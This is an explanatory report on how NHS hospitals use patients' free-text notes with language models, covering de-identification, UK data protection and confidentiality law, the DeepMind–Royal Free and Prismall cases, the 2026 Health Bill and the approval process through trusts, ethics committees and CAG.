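# Patient notes and language models in NHS hospitals: privacy, law and oversight

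## What is clinical text, and what do language models do with it?

Apart from scans and other images, a hospital record in the United Kingdom consists of coded data and clinical text. Coded data are entries that staff pick from a fixed list, in which each code stands for one diagnosis, drug or procedure. Two widely used lists are SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms, and ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Clinical text, also called free text or notes, is whatever staff write in ordinary language. Language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to sort text, extract facts from it or write more. Hospitals and universities build and test these models on clinical text. Patients spoke to their doctors in confidence, so using their notes this way raises questions of privacy law, oversight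 and public trust.

### What a note holds that codes miss

Clinical text includes the history taken from the patient, examination sheets, doctors' and nurses' daily entries, surgical forms, specialist test reports and discharge letters (Assale, Dui and colleagues, 2019, *The Revival of the Notes Field*). It also includes clinic letters and radiology reports. These documents vary widely. A radiology report is short and deals with one scan, a clinic letter usually opens with a name, an address and a date of birth, and ward notes are written in shorthand for colleagues who already know the patient. A UK citizens' jury study, *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, gives an example of such shorthand from general practice. The typed note "Rev 4 w ?refer pyscho ger" appears beside the code for a referral to a psychogeriatrician. The question mark shows that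 the referral is still only a possibility, which the code cannot record.

Here is an invented discharge summary with fairly ordinary contents:

> Margaret Ellery, 78. Admitted 3 March after a fall on the platform at the reopening of Alderby station. Found to be in AF, rate 130. CT head: no bleed. Started apixaban and bisoprolol. Had stopped her ramipril at Christmas because of the cough and didn't like to tell the GP. Mother died of a stroke at 61. Lives with son Daniel, her only carer, who is in treatment for alcohol dependence. ?early memory problems. Dr Osei has apologised to the family for the missed dose on Tuesday night. GP please repeat ECG in 6 weeks.

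The coded record of this stay would probably include atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat, written "AF" in the note), the fall and the two new drugs. It would probably omit why she stopped the old drug, the doubt about her memory and her situation at home. Codes exist for several of these, but staff enter them less often. *A survey on clinical natural language processing in the United Kingdom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that symptoms, adverse drug reactions, smoking, drinking, living arrangements and family history appear more often and in more depth in free text than in coded data.

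The summary also describes people other than the patient. Daniel's treatment is health information about him, stored in his mother's record, and the apology is information about a named employee. A hospital that asked Mrs Ellery's permission to use her notes would still not have asked Daniel or the employee.

Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, measured how far codes and notes overlap in the records of 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners. Their software extracted clinical concepts from the notes and looked for the closest match in meaning among the codes. They used 1,764 pairs judged by hand to help set the cut-off for a match. Only 13% of the concepts in the text had a coded counterpart, while 42% of the coded entries had a counterpart in the text. Visits for depression yielded almost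 12 text concepts for each coded event, compared with little more than one for diabetes. Hospital records may differ, and extraction software both misses concepts and finds false ones, but such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Is 80% of the record unstructured?

Papers on this subject often give an estimate that 80% of electronic record data is unstructured. Au Yeung, Shek and colleagues (2024) do so in *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers*, citing a two-page article by Kong from 2019. A 2025 review, *Generative AI Models in Time-Varying Biomedical Data*, likewise says that clinical narratives make up 80% of records. Assale and colleagues had already called the figure "oft-mentioned (but never proved)". Seinen and colleagues, who list Kong among those repeating the claim, say it rests on business data and point to a 2013 article by Murdoch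 and Detsky.

In business, the claim has not been traced to its source. *How much structure do you carry* (Vinson, 2008) quotes it as a claim about "business-related information". In *Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend*, Mancini, a former president of AIIM (a trade body for information management), describes his search for the source. He found only a mention of a 1998 report by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand, and nobody produced a copy when he offered free membership for one. He then asked 500 executives to guess the unstructured share in their own organisations, and their guesses averaged 63%. An earlier survey of data managers, in TDWI's *Unstructured Data* (2007), had put unstructured data at 31% and semi-structured data at 22%, though its respondents worked mostly with structured data, which may have biased their answers towards it.

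The 80% figure also doesn't always mean the same thing. According to Fortune (2017), the biostatistician John Quackenbush said that an average hospital generates about 665 terabytes of data a year, about four-fifths of it unstructured. That share included images and video, which take up far more storage than text. No known measurement supports the 80% figure as a claim about notes. The Dutch overlap study gives a much better reason to think that notes matter.

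### What makes a note identifiable

Mrs Ellery's name is a direct identifier, as her NHS number would be, because each identifies a single person. Her fall at the station is an indirect identifier, because most people in Alderby would know who she is from the fall, her age and the date together. De-identification means removing or replacing such details. Software can blank a name field in a coded table quite easily, but the station is mentioned mid-sentence, so a program has to recognise it as a clue to her identity before removing it.

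De-identified notes are not necessarily anonymous in law. If the hospital replaces the patient's name with a key and separately keeps a list that links keys to patients, the notes are pseudonymised data, and someone with the list can trace them back to the patient. Information is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Data protection law does not apply to anonymous information.

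The purpose of a use also matters. Staff wrote the summary for direct care, meaning the care of an individual patient by the people treating her. Research, planning and product development are different purposes, even when the same hospital uses the same document for them.

### Five ways a model can meet a note

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Uses of a note can differ in who or what reads it and in whether the parameters change as a result.

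In pretraining, a program has the model predict missing or following words in very large amounts of text, correcting the model's parameters as it goes. No person needs to read the notes. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as apixaban often appearing near atrial fibrillation. It may also retain particular records in a form that someone could detect or reproduce, which is known as memorisation.

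Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection of text that fits the model to a task. When the collection contains patient notes, software processes most of the text, but developers commonly look at samples, and the model's parameters can retain traces of the notes, as they can after pretraining. Fine-tuning doesn't have to use patient notes. Au Yeung and colleagues built a trial model called NHS-LLM by tuning Meta's LLaMA 13B, and the sources they name are public: the NHS website's pages on conditions and the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments.

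In labelling, clinicians read the notes and mark, for example, each mention of a disease. Developers can then train a model on these labels, or evaluators can check a model's output against them. Labelling alone leaves no information from the notes in a model. Training a model on the labels is fine-tuning, and some labelling tools do this while the clinician works.

A note can also reach a trained model in a prompt, which is the text that a user or hospital system gives the model. For example, a prompt might contain the note and a request to draft a letter to the GP. The model processes the note and responds without changing its parameters. Copies of the note may remain in the hospital's or the supplier's logs. If the supplier later trains a model on those logs, the note would become part of that model's training data.

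Testing does not change the parameters either. Evaluators run the model on notes with known answers, and they usually read the notes themselves where the model's output differs from those answers. They keep the scores and files of the output. They also have to keep the test notes out of the training data, because a model that has been trained on the answers will score too well.

When patient notes are used to prompt or test a model, privacy depends mostly on where the text is sent and who sees it. A model pretrained or fine-tuned on notes may also retain some information about patients, and anyone who receives a copy of the model receives that information too.

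### CogStack and MedCAT

Much of the British work on hospital notes uses two tools that perform simpler tasks than writing letters. CogStack finds documents and MedCAT turns their contents into codes.

According to the project's page *CogStack*, the software first extracts clinic letters, admission and discharge summaries and radiology reports from a hospital's separate record systems. These documents can be Word files, PDFs or images. CogStack puts them in one database with the structured results and indexes them, so staff can search millions of entries almost instantly. A search for "apixaban" would find Mrs Ellery's summary, but a search for "atrial fibrillation" would miss it because her doctor wrote "AF".

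MedCAT, the Medical Concept Annotation Tool, finds the words that name a clinical concept and links them to a code, so that "AF", "afib" and "atrial fibrillation" all receive SNOMED CT code 49436004. Further labels can record the context. Without them, "no bleed" is recorded as a bleed, and a mother's stroke mentioned in her daughter's notes is recorded as the daughter's.

Software then adds up the mentions for each patient. Au Yeung and colleagues warn against trusting a single mention, because one mention of hypertension in a long history may only reflect that the patient was nervous that day. The project team decides how many mentions imply the disease, and clinicians check the result by reading a set of patients' documents.

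To train MedCAT for a new project, the team first decides how specific the codes should be, for example whether "diabetes" is enough or type 1 and type 2 need separate codes. Clinicians then label a set of documents, including some that they all label so that the team can measure how far they agree. The team typically trains the model on 80% of the labelled material and tests it on the other 20%. It reviews every case where the model and the clinician disagree, corrects the clinician's mistakes and retrains the model, repeating this until no such mistakes remain. Clinicians who see the model's answer while revising labels may be influenced by it, so the final check against documents that clinicians read for themselves is better evidence of the model's accuracy.

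### The service at King's College Hospital

Au Yeung and colleagues describe what they call the first language-processing service inside the NHS, which developed around these tools at King's College Hospital in London. CogStack also runs at two neighbouring trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and the South London and Maudsley. The team consists of clinicians, developers and researchers. By 2024, clinicians from the hospital's specialties had produced 26,086 labels across 556 SNOMED CT concepts, an average of about 47 per concept. That is a modest number for teaching a program all the ways doctors write each concept.

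The team keeps labelling in-house for two reasons. Clinical text identifies patients, so sending it to a service such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, as companies in other industries do, risks a serious breach. Local clinicians also know the hospital's own abbreviations and what a colleague is likely to have meant. But labelling takes up their time. The paper describes the task as repetitive and tedious, and reports that projects went best where the clinicians had a definite question of their own to answer.

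Those projects include a study during the Covid-19 pandemic, which found no link between a common group of blood-pressure drugs and severe infection, and an audit across several trusts of the other illnesses that stroke patients have. The audit is relevant to clinical coding, a large manual job in which an NHS department of 25 to 30 people usually codes more than 20,000 cases a month. The team has also de-identified and stored over two million documents. The first version of Foresight, a model that forecasts a patient's next clinical event, used concepts from King's notes, while the later national version used coded data. All of this comes from the service's own account, which gives more information about activity than about error rates.

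King's was unusual. Wu and colleagues reviewed 107 papers from publicly funded projects in UK clinical language processing, and only six described a tool in use in the NHS. One had text generation as its main task. Most were about finding concepts, sorting documents or similar kinds of extraction, and some dealt with published literature rather than patients' records. The review found 94 projects between 2007 and early 2022, worth £41.97 million, up from two in 2012, worth £0.37 million. It ends before ChatGPT appeared, so it does not cover the models that can now do much of this work from a prompt. The main barriers Wu and colleagues identified include a shortage of labelled data, a lack of computing power where the data are held, and difficulty getting access to hospital data.

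### Who holds the notes

Access depends first on the body that holds the record. In England that is usually an NHS trust or foundation trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals. The trust is normally the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that stores or analyses notes on the trust's instructions is a data processor. If the company used the notes for its own product, it would be deciding the purpose and so would become a controller itself, with a controller's duties.

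In England, integrated care boards sit above the trusts and plan and pay for local services. NHS England oversees the whole English system and runs its national data collections. In Scotland and Wales, health boards both plan care and run most hospitals. In Northern Ireland, health and social care trusts provide both services. Each devolved government is responsible for its own system.

The government announced on 13 March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England, and planned to complete its merger into the Department of Health and Social Care by March 2027, according to the summary of impact assessments for the *Health Bill* (2026). The bill would also create a single patient record and make integrated care boards answer directly to the department, according to The King's Fund's *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)*. It passed from the Commons to the House of Lords on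 9 September 2026. UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) page, updated on 26 November, still showed it there, with committee amendments dated 24 November. NHS England keeps its functions until Parliament passes the bill and the transfer takes effect.

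## When may a hospital use notes without asking each patient?

A hospital can often use notes without asking each patient, but it must comply with both data protection law and the common law duty of confidentiality. Data protection law is mainly the UK GDPR (the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit) and the Data Protection Act 2018. The duty of confidentiality, which judges developed case by case, binds people who receive information in confidence. A use can comply with one and breach the other. Confidentiality is usually harder to satisfy, because public bodies have several ways to proceed without consent under data protection law but few under the common law.

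Data protection law covers only living people, while the duty of confidentiality continues after death. If a trust trains a model on ten-year-old letters from an elderly care ward, data protection law may no longer cover most of the patients, but the trust still owes all of them confidentiality.

### The lawful bases for using health data

Article 6 of the UK GDPR lists the lawful bases for using personal data, and a controller needs at least one. An NHS trust normally relies on Article 6(1)(e), known as public task, because statute gives it the job of providing care. Universities usually rely on it for research too. A company has no public task, so it normally relies on legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f), and has to weigh its own interests against the patients'.

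Health information needs a further justification. Article 9 prohibits its use unless a listed condition applies, and hospitals rely mostly on two. Article 9(2)(h) covers providing care and managing health services, provided that a health professional, or someone with an equivalent duty of secrecy, is responsible for the work. Article 9(2)(j) covers research, which Schedule 1 of the 2018 Act also requires to have safeguards and be in the public interest.

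Both articles list consent, but hospitals seldom rely on it for data protection purposes. Consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful when the person asking also runs the ward. Patients can also withdraw it at any time, which is a problem once a model has trained on their notes. People who join a clinical study do sign consent forms, but those normally deal with ethics and confidentiality, and the trust's lawful basis is still public task.

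### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the research provisions, and its main data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Data Matters* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Bevan Brittan. Scientific research now means "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whoever funds it and whether or not it is commercial. Much of this wording comes from the GDPR's explanatory recitals, so the change is smaller than it looks, but it gives a company building a clinical model a stronger basis for calling the work research.

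But the public interest condition in Schedule 1 still applies. A company using identifiable health data would have to show that its work is both scientific and in the public interest. Adjusting a commercial product to format letters more neatly might fail both tests.

The Act also restates when a controller may reuse data for a new purpose. Research with the required safeguards counts as compatible with the original purpose but still needs its own lawful basis. A hospital that reuses its own notes for research need not notify each patient if doing so would take disproportionate effort. People may now consent to an area of research before the exact study is known. The safeguards are much as before. Researchers should use no more identifying detail than the work needs, and they must not cause substantial damage or distress. They also must not use the data to make decisions about particular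 people, except in approved medical research.

The duty of confidentiality still applies to a project that meets every condition in the 2025 Act, so the project may have no right to access the notes.

### Ways to use confidential information lawfully

The most common justification is consent, which is often unspoken. A patient who agrees to see a cardiologist expects the cardiologist to read the GP's letter, and the law treats this as implied consent. Because implied consent depends on what patients would expect, it covers direct care and very little else. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, extends it to local clinical audit (checking care against a standard), provided the treating team or its support staff do the audit and patients can find out about it and object.

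If research on identifiable notes relies on consent, that consent must be explicit. Getting it may be impractical for a large set of old records. Some patients will have died or moved, and those who reply may differ from those who don't, which would skew the results.

The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002, which operate under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, allow people to use confidential patient information without consent and without breaching confidence. The Health Research Authority decides research applications and the Secretary of State decides the others, both after advice from the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG).

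The power can be used only for medical purposes, which include medical research and the management of health services, and only when there is no reasonably practicable alternative, taking account of cost and available technology. The regulations cannot serve mainly to decide the treatment of particular patients, and the work must still comply with data protection law. Support under section 251 permits a trust to share notes, but the trust can refuse.

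Sometimes another law requires or authorises disclosure. A court can order it, and doctors must report certain infectious diseases. Section 259 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 lets NHS England require hospitals to supply information for national collections, and a hospital that complies does not breach confidence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers used a different part of the 2002 regulations to require sharing across the NHS.

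Finally, a doctor may disclose information when the public interest outweighs confidentiality. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist sent his report on a patient who had killed five people to the hospital detaining the patient, because he feared the authorities were underestimating the danger. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision. That case concerned a single disclosure and a serious risk. Training a model on every patient's letters would be very hard to justify on the same ground, because the benefit is diffuse and section 251 already provides a procedure for using notes without consent.

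Section 251 applies only in England and Wales. Scotland has no equivalent statute, so its health boards rely on consent, de-identification or a judgement about the public interest. Northern Ireland has a 2016 Act that allows similar regulations, but researchers cannot use it until the Department of Health makes those regulations.

### Who may read the notes in order to de-identify them?

If a hospital could turn its notes into anonymous information, neither body of law would prevent their use. But a person or a program has to read the identifiable notes first. At five minutes each, 10,000 discharge summaries would take one person more than 800 hours, so in practice software does most of the reading and people check samples.

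Under data protection law, removing identifiers from patient notes is itself a use of personal data, so it needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition. A trust can normally rely on public task as the lawful basis, and on the Article 9 condition that fits the eventual purpose.

Confidentiality is less straightforward. The leading case is *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics* (1999). A company wanted to buy data from pharmacists on what GPs prescribed, and the pharmacists' software would leave out patients' names. The Court of Appeal found no breach of confidence because the scheme did not harm the patients' privacy and so would not trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience.

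A trust can make a similar argument if its own staff run the software and it releases only anonymous text. But the company wanted only the doctor, the drug and the quantity, whereas a discharge summary can contain indirect identifiers, such as Mrs Ellery's fall at the station. If the software misses one, the released text may still identify the patient, and the argument fails.

University researchers or company engineers from outside the hospital who check the software's output against the original notes are reading confidential patient information, so they need consent or section 251 support. The 2002 regulations allow this support for work that makes patients harder to identify. A project may therefore need section 251 support for the few weeks it takes to de-identify the notes, but not for the years of research that follow.

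### When does the national data opt-out apply?

Since 2018, patients in England have been able to register a national data opt-out if they do not want the health service to use their confidential patient information for research and planning. Before releasing a dataset, a hospital checks the NHS numbers in it against the register and removes the whole record of anyone who has opted out. The opt-out still applies after the patient dies.

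In practice, the opt-out applies mainly to projects that rely on section 251 support, but CAG can advise an exemption for these. It does not apply to direct care, to a study the patient has specifically agreed to join, or to disclosures that the law requires or an overriding public interest justifies. It also does not apply to information that meets the Information Commissioner's standard for anonymisation, because this is no longer confidential patient information. Hospitals therefore usually keep opted-out patients' data in datasets that they treat as anonymous.

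Whether a patient's opt-out applies can depend on who removes the identifiers from the notes. Suppose two trusts each want to create a de-identified dataset. At one, trust staff remove the identifiers, and the dataset includes notes from patients who opted out. The other brings in a university team with section 251 support, so it normally has to remove those patients' notes first. Many people who register an opt-out probably don't expect this difference.

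The opt-out check also applies only to the patient whose record it is. If Mrs Ellery's son Daniel had opted out, a search on his mother's NHS number would not detect it, and the sentence about his treatment for alcohol dependence would stay in her summary.

### One set of summaries, four uses

Suppose a trust in England holds 10,000 discharge summaries, including Mrs Ellery's, and uses them in four ways. A model summarises each patient's last stay for the doctor at the next appointment. The ward team audits whether the summaries explain why a drug was stopped. Researchers at the trust train a model to find early signs of memory problems. A company trains a product on the summaries and sells it to other hospitals.

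| Use | Data protection | Confidentiality | National data opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct care | Public task; provision of care | Implied consent | Does not apply |
| Local audit | Public task; management of health services | Implied consent if the care team or its support staff do the audit; otherwise usually section 251 support | Applies only if the audit relies on section 251 |
| Research inside the trust | Public task; research in the public interest | Explicit consent, section 251 support, or anonymous information | Applies under section 251, unless exempt |
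| A company's product | Legitimate interests for the company, plus the research condition if the work qualifies; neither for anonymous information | Explicit consent, section 251 support for a medical purpose, or anonymous information | Applies under section 251, unless exempt |

An organisation's legal role can change without any file changing hands. A company that runs a ward's summarising tool starts as the trust's processor. If it keeps the summaries to improve the next version of the tool, it becomes a controller, and patients' implied consent does not cover the new purpose. Contracts that allow "service improvement" are therefore worth reading carefully.

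Which row applies to research also depends on who does it. Doctors studying the notes of patients they treated generally don't need section 251 support, because nobody new reads the notes. They probably do need it if a data scientist from the university joins them and opens the identifiable files.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

The best-known British case began when one of these uses was mistaken for another. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to work with DeepMind, Google's London AI company, on an app called Streams. The app was meant to warn doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It applied a standard NHS formula and did not use machine learning.

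From November 2015 the trust sent DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. These were largely structured data, such as test results, diagnoses and details of admissions, some going back five years. They could reveal that a patient had HIV, had taken an overdose or had had an abortion. Patients were not told, and the scale of the data sharing became public in April 2016, when New Scientist obtained the agreement.

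The trust argued that patients had given implied consent because it was providing direct care. It said it had to test the app for safety before doctors relied on it, and that realistic testing needed real records. This argument has some merit, since an untested alert could harm patients. But during the tests nobody was using the app to treat the people whose records it held, and most of them had no kidney injury for it to find. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian (the official who advises on patient confidentiality), wrote to the trust in February 2017 that implied consent was not an appropriate basis for the transfer, because the records were transferred to test the app, a use patients would not reasonably have expected.

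The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, reached a similar conclusion in July 2017. She found that the trust had breached the Data Protection Act 1998, the law at the time. The trust had not adequately informed patients, so they could not easily object. Its contract gave it too little control over DeepMind's handling of the data, and it had not shown that a safety test needed 1.6 million records. The trust was responsible as the data controller, but the Commissioner did not fine it. It signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an independent audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and found in 2018 that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful. The Commissioner closed the matter in 2019.

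A trust planning the same test now might describe it as research under the 2025 definition, which could help with the lawful basis. The trust would still need a legal way to use the notes despite the duty of confidentiality, and would have to explain why it needed so many records.

### Why the claim in Prismall v Google failed

Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the whole group of about 1.6 million. He first relied on data protection law but dropped that claim after the Supreme Court's decision in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), which made such group claims very hard to bring. He then claimed for misuse of private information, a civil wrong that covers information a person can reasonably expect to keep private.

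Prismall used a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same interest without them having to sign up. But the patients' records differed greatly. One might reveal an abortion, while another might record a single visit about a minor complaint that the patient had already described publicly. To avoid examining 1.6 million cases individually, Prismall's lawyers had to argue only from what every member of the group had in common.

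The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the claimant's appeal in December 2024. The courts held that the facts shared by all the patients were not enough to show that each had a reasonable expectation of privacy or had suffered more than a trivial intrusion.

The courts did not decide that the transfer was lawful. A patient with a sensitive record could still bring an individual claim, but the costs would probably exceed any damages. Patients therefore depend mostly on the Information Commissioner to act for them when a hospital transfers a large number of notes.

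### What the Health Bill would change

The Health Bill, still before the House of Lords, would change who can decide to share a hospital's notes. According to UK Parliament, the Bill was introduced on 14 May 2026 and had its second reading in the Commons on 1 June, and committee hearings ran until 16 July. The Lords second reading was scheduled for 13 October. On 1 December, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) still argued for writing patient rights into the Bill.

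The bill's single patient record would bring together a person's health and social care information from across England for patients and the staff treating them. The bill would add sections 250E and 250F to the 2006 Act, which would let the Secretary of State create the record through regulations. Hill Dickinson's *The Single Patient Record*, another law firm's summary, explains that ministers would have to consult on the regulations and get both Houses to approve them.

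At present a trust usually decides whether to share its notes, but the regulations could require it to, with financial penalties for refusal. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that the government's explanatory notes set no limit on who might have to contribute patient information, and give private providers and IT suppliers as examples. The information may well include clinical text. Department officials told the trade publication Pulse that patients may be able to read correspondence between GPs and specialists through the record (*DHSC set to become data controller for GP data*).

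It is not yet clear who would control the combined record. According to HTN's *Health bill in House of Commons draws questions on data privacy* (2026), the Health Secretary told MPs that it "does not move data from one system to another" and only builds links between them. But in a written answer on 10 June, *Medical Records* (2026), Merron, a health minister, said the government had not decided how to deliver the record or who would be its controller. The government's starting position was that hospitals and GP practices would remain controllers of what they hold and share, and that the record's operator would also become a controller where it decides how and why to use the data. Pulse understood that the operator was likely to be the Department of Health and Social Care.

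The sharpest dispute is about confidentiality. In the version before the Commons committee in July, section 250E(3) would let regulations provide that using information in accordance with them "does not breach any obligation of confidence". The National Data Guardian wanted this removed, according to written evidence from the health-education platform Eden Openly. She argued that implied consent and existing duties to share already support direct care, and that the clause would also lift confidentiality from later uses of information in the record. She proposed lifting the duty of confidence only for supplying information to the record, as section 259 of the 2012 Act does for national collections. This seems the better design because it would deal with the government's worry that hospitals will withhold data for fear of breaching confidence, while still requiring a justification for later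 uses of the notes.

Ministers have promised safeguards, including access limited by role and a log of who has opened each record. Eden Openly objected that the bill guaranteed none of them. The bill required the Secretary of State to consider the need for adequate safeguards and left their content to regulations.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill: single patient record* fact sheet (2026) states that the bill creates no new legal route for research or planning. Anyone who wanted the record's contents for those purposes would need an existing route, such as the 2002 regulations, so the bill changes less for research and model training than some critics fear. The department hopes to give all patients a core set of their data from 2028 and to include the full range by 2030.

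These routes may change. Understanding Patient Data's *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a briefing written with two charity groups, notes that the government is reviewing the national data opt-out and may reform the 2002 regulations to speed up researchers' access. It also warns that the infrastructure for the new record could later support AI development, and asks Parliament to decide how any such expansion would be authorised. The Secretary of State already decides section 251 applications that are not for research, so if the department also controlled the single patient record, ministers could be ruling on requests to use data their own department holds.

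### The 2026 call for evidence

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also asked in 2026 for views on whether data law suits current technology, in a call for evidence titled "Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies". The call could lead to new proposals, but it has not changed the rules on hospital notes.

In its response, the privacy campaign group medConfidential argued that removing names does not make records safe. It said the dates of a person's health events can identify them, because an AI system that has processed newspaper reports could match those dates to reported incidents. Mrs Ellery's fall at the station reopening is one such event. The group also asked for every patient to have a complete list of how their data had been used and a single button to stop all optional uses. Patients have neither under the current rules, and the opt-out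 does not cover notes that a hospital considers anonymous.

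## Who has to approve a project?

A project that uses a hospital's notes normally needs the trust's agreement. If people outside the care team will read identifiable notes for research without patients' consent, the project also needs a favourable opinion from an ethics committee and section 251 support from the Health Research Authority (HRA), the body that oversees health research in England. Many of the other officials and committees who see the proposal can only advise.

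Suppose a university team wants to fine-tune a model on 30,000 cardiology clinic letters from the trust that treated Mrs Ellery. The model would list each drug that a doctor stopped and the reason. Trust software would first remove identifiers from the letters. The project would need section 251 support because a data scientist from the university would then compare 500 of those letters with the originals.

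### Inside the trust

The cardiologist leading the project takes the protocol to the trust's research office and its Caldicott Guardian, a senior member of staff, often the medical director, who advises on patient confidentiality. The Guardian would ask who will see the letters, whether fewer than 500 would be enough, and whether the use would surprise patients. The advice does not legally bind the trust's board, but few boards would overrule it. The UK Caldicott Guardian Council's *Council Meeting* records the results of a survey of 1,144 Guardians, in which AI was among the topics that interested them most.

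Every trust must have a data protection officer, who advises on data protection law. The trust may not tell the officer what to conclude. It can go ahead against the officer's advice, but it should record why.

Both will want to see the data protection impact assessment. The UK GDPR requires one before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk, and training a model on thousands of patients' letters almost certainly qualifies. The assessment must describe the use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks.

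For the cardiology project, the team would trace the letters from the record system to the computer that trains the model, name the people who can open them and say when the copies will be deleted. It would have to consider relatives mentioned in the letters, such as Mrs Ellery's son Daniel, and judge whether the finished model might contain personal data. If the trust cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the Information Commissioner before starting.

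NHS England reviews such assessments for products on its Federated Data Platform. Trusts use the platform, which is built on software from the American company Palantir, for tasks such as managing waiting lists. *FDP Data Governance Group* (2025) records a meeting on 11 September 2025 about adding a language model that reads clinic letters and identifies actions for administrators. The reviewers were concerned about risks to patients and approved the updated assessment on condition that it dealt with their points. Too few members attended for a quorum, so members had four more days to comment remotely. At a meeting in July, the reviewers had asked the developers of a staff rota tool to examine the implications of including free text, according to the minutes of that meeting.

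The letter-reading tool helps run the service and is not research, so a research ethics committee would not normally review it. A model that reads clinic letters may therefore get less outside scrutiny when it affects patients' appointments than when a university studies it, although device regulation may also apply.

Many trusts also have a data access committee, which considers who wants the data, why, and how the public would benefit. If the trust has given the committee the final decision, its refusal ends the project. At South London and Maudsley, a committee led by people who use the trust's services considers every proposal to search its de-identified mental health notes (Jones, Ford and colleagues, 2020, *Toward the Development of Data Governance Standards for Using Clinical Free-Text Data*). Each researcher there needs either a contract with the trust or an accreditation called a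 research passport, and at least one team member must hold a trust contract and act as guarantor. Patients make up half of the committee that approves users of the Eastern England Secure Data Environment, according to Rutter's *Health data is one of the UK's greatest unrealised assets*.

### The ethics committee

Research does not normally need review by an NHS research ethics committee if it uses existing data from which the researchers cannot identify anyone. The cardiology project does need review because it uses the 500 original letters. The team applies through a national online system and submits its protocol, evidence that other scientists have reviewed the protocol, and any information written for patients.

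The committee consists of volunteers, at least a third of them lay people, and has 60 days to give an opinion, not counting time spent waiting for applicants to answer questions. It can refuse a favourable opinion if, for example, the research question is too weak to justify the intrusion. For a study that only uses data, the opinion is binding mainly under NHS policy, not statute, but in practice a trust would not release the letters without a favourable opinion.

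HRA staff separately check the contracts and legal compliance. Even after HRA approval, the trust has to confirm that it has the staff and equipment for the project, and it can decline.

The Health Research Authority's *Low risk, high quality structured data from outpatient letters (HIPS)* describes a real project that resembles the invented one. A research team planned to develop tools for outpatient letters at the Northern Care Alliance, an NHS trust in Greater Manchester. The trust's staff would then run the tools on all the rheumatology, dermatology and neurology letters in the sample. To answer their clinical questions, the researchers would receive tables of extracted facts with each patient's age, gender and postcode. A Bristol committee gave a favourable opinion on 28 February 2024, when the team had not yet sought section 251 support. The design should be easier to justify because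 outsiders would have contact with the letters mostly during the development stage.

A more recent case is OncoLlama, a language model. OneLondon (2025), the partnership behind London's secure data environment, describes it as an NHS-developed AI tool for the clinical notes of people with cancer. OneLondon's *Cancer and neoplasms* page dates the tool's ethical approval to July 2026.

### What CAG asks for

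The cardiology team would ask for section 251 support for two purposes listed in the 2002 regulations: making patients harder to identify, and giving someone access to the information to do so. The HRA decides whether to grant support after taking advice from CAG, whose published minutes give a good idea of the questions to expect.

In March 2025 a CAG sub-committee considered a plan to train models on the chest X-rays of 1,500 children with cystic fibrosis, according to the Health Research Authority's *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee* (2025). University Hospital Southampton would send pseudonymised images and related patient data to the University of Southampton, where models would learn to predict the scores specialists give the images. Like the cardiology project, this one would use a trust's records to train a university's model, though the data were not clinical text.

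CAG had asked for evidence of public involvement and copies of all material telling patients about the study and how to opt out. It recommended full support on condition that the applicants correct the poster and information sheet, have a public group review them, and report back within three months. NHS England also had to confirm that the trust met its data security standard. The minutes don't record anyone asking whether a trained model might retain information about a child. That may be reasonable for a model that outputs scores, but the question would be worth asking about a model that writes text.

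CAG does ask about free text. According to the Health Research Authority's *Sub Committee Minutes September 2023* (2023), it asked the applicants for a project linking GP and hospital records in Newcastle whether they would use any and, if so, how they would anonymise it. They replied that the trusts' own informatics teams would use language-processing software to search for particular diagnoses and medicines. The March 2025 meeting papers show that CAG asked the team testing an alert for motor neurone disease in up to 30 GP practices how many case notes researchers would read. The team said up to 450 of about 960 that might be relevant, and CAG raised no further queries. The cardiology team should expect to justify its own figure of 500.

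Some of CAG's conditions are stricter than others. A bowel cancer registry at the University of Oxford had to get CAG's approval for its communications plan before it received any confidential information. Researchers studying genetic testing in Wales had presented their project to a Women's Institute branch, but their account of the public's views did not mention using confidential information without consent. CAG recommended support anyway and told them to discuss this use of information with patient representatives and report back at the first annual review, by which time they could have been using it for months.

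Once the HRA gives support, the trust applies the national data opt-out, signs an agreement with the university and arranges an honorary contract for the data scientist. The data scientist can then start reading the letters.

### What the national advisers and the regulator can do

The National Data Guardian advises ministers and organisations and can publish guidance that NHS bodies must take into account, but cannot approve or block the cardiology project or fine anyone. Some of the Guardian's advice determines which projects need to go to CAG. Minutes from the Guardian's advisory panel describe talks with CAG and NHS England about whether checking the quality of cancer screening counts as direct care. Panel members also discussed whether the same reasoning could apply to checks on AI tools.

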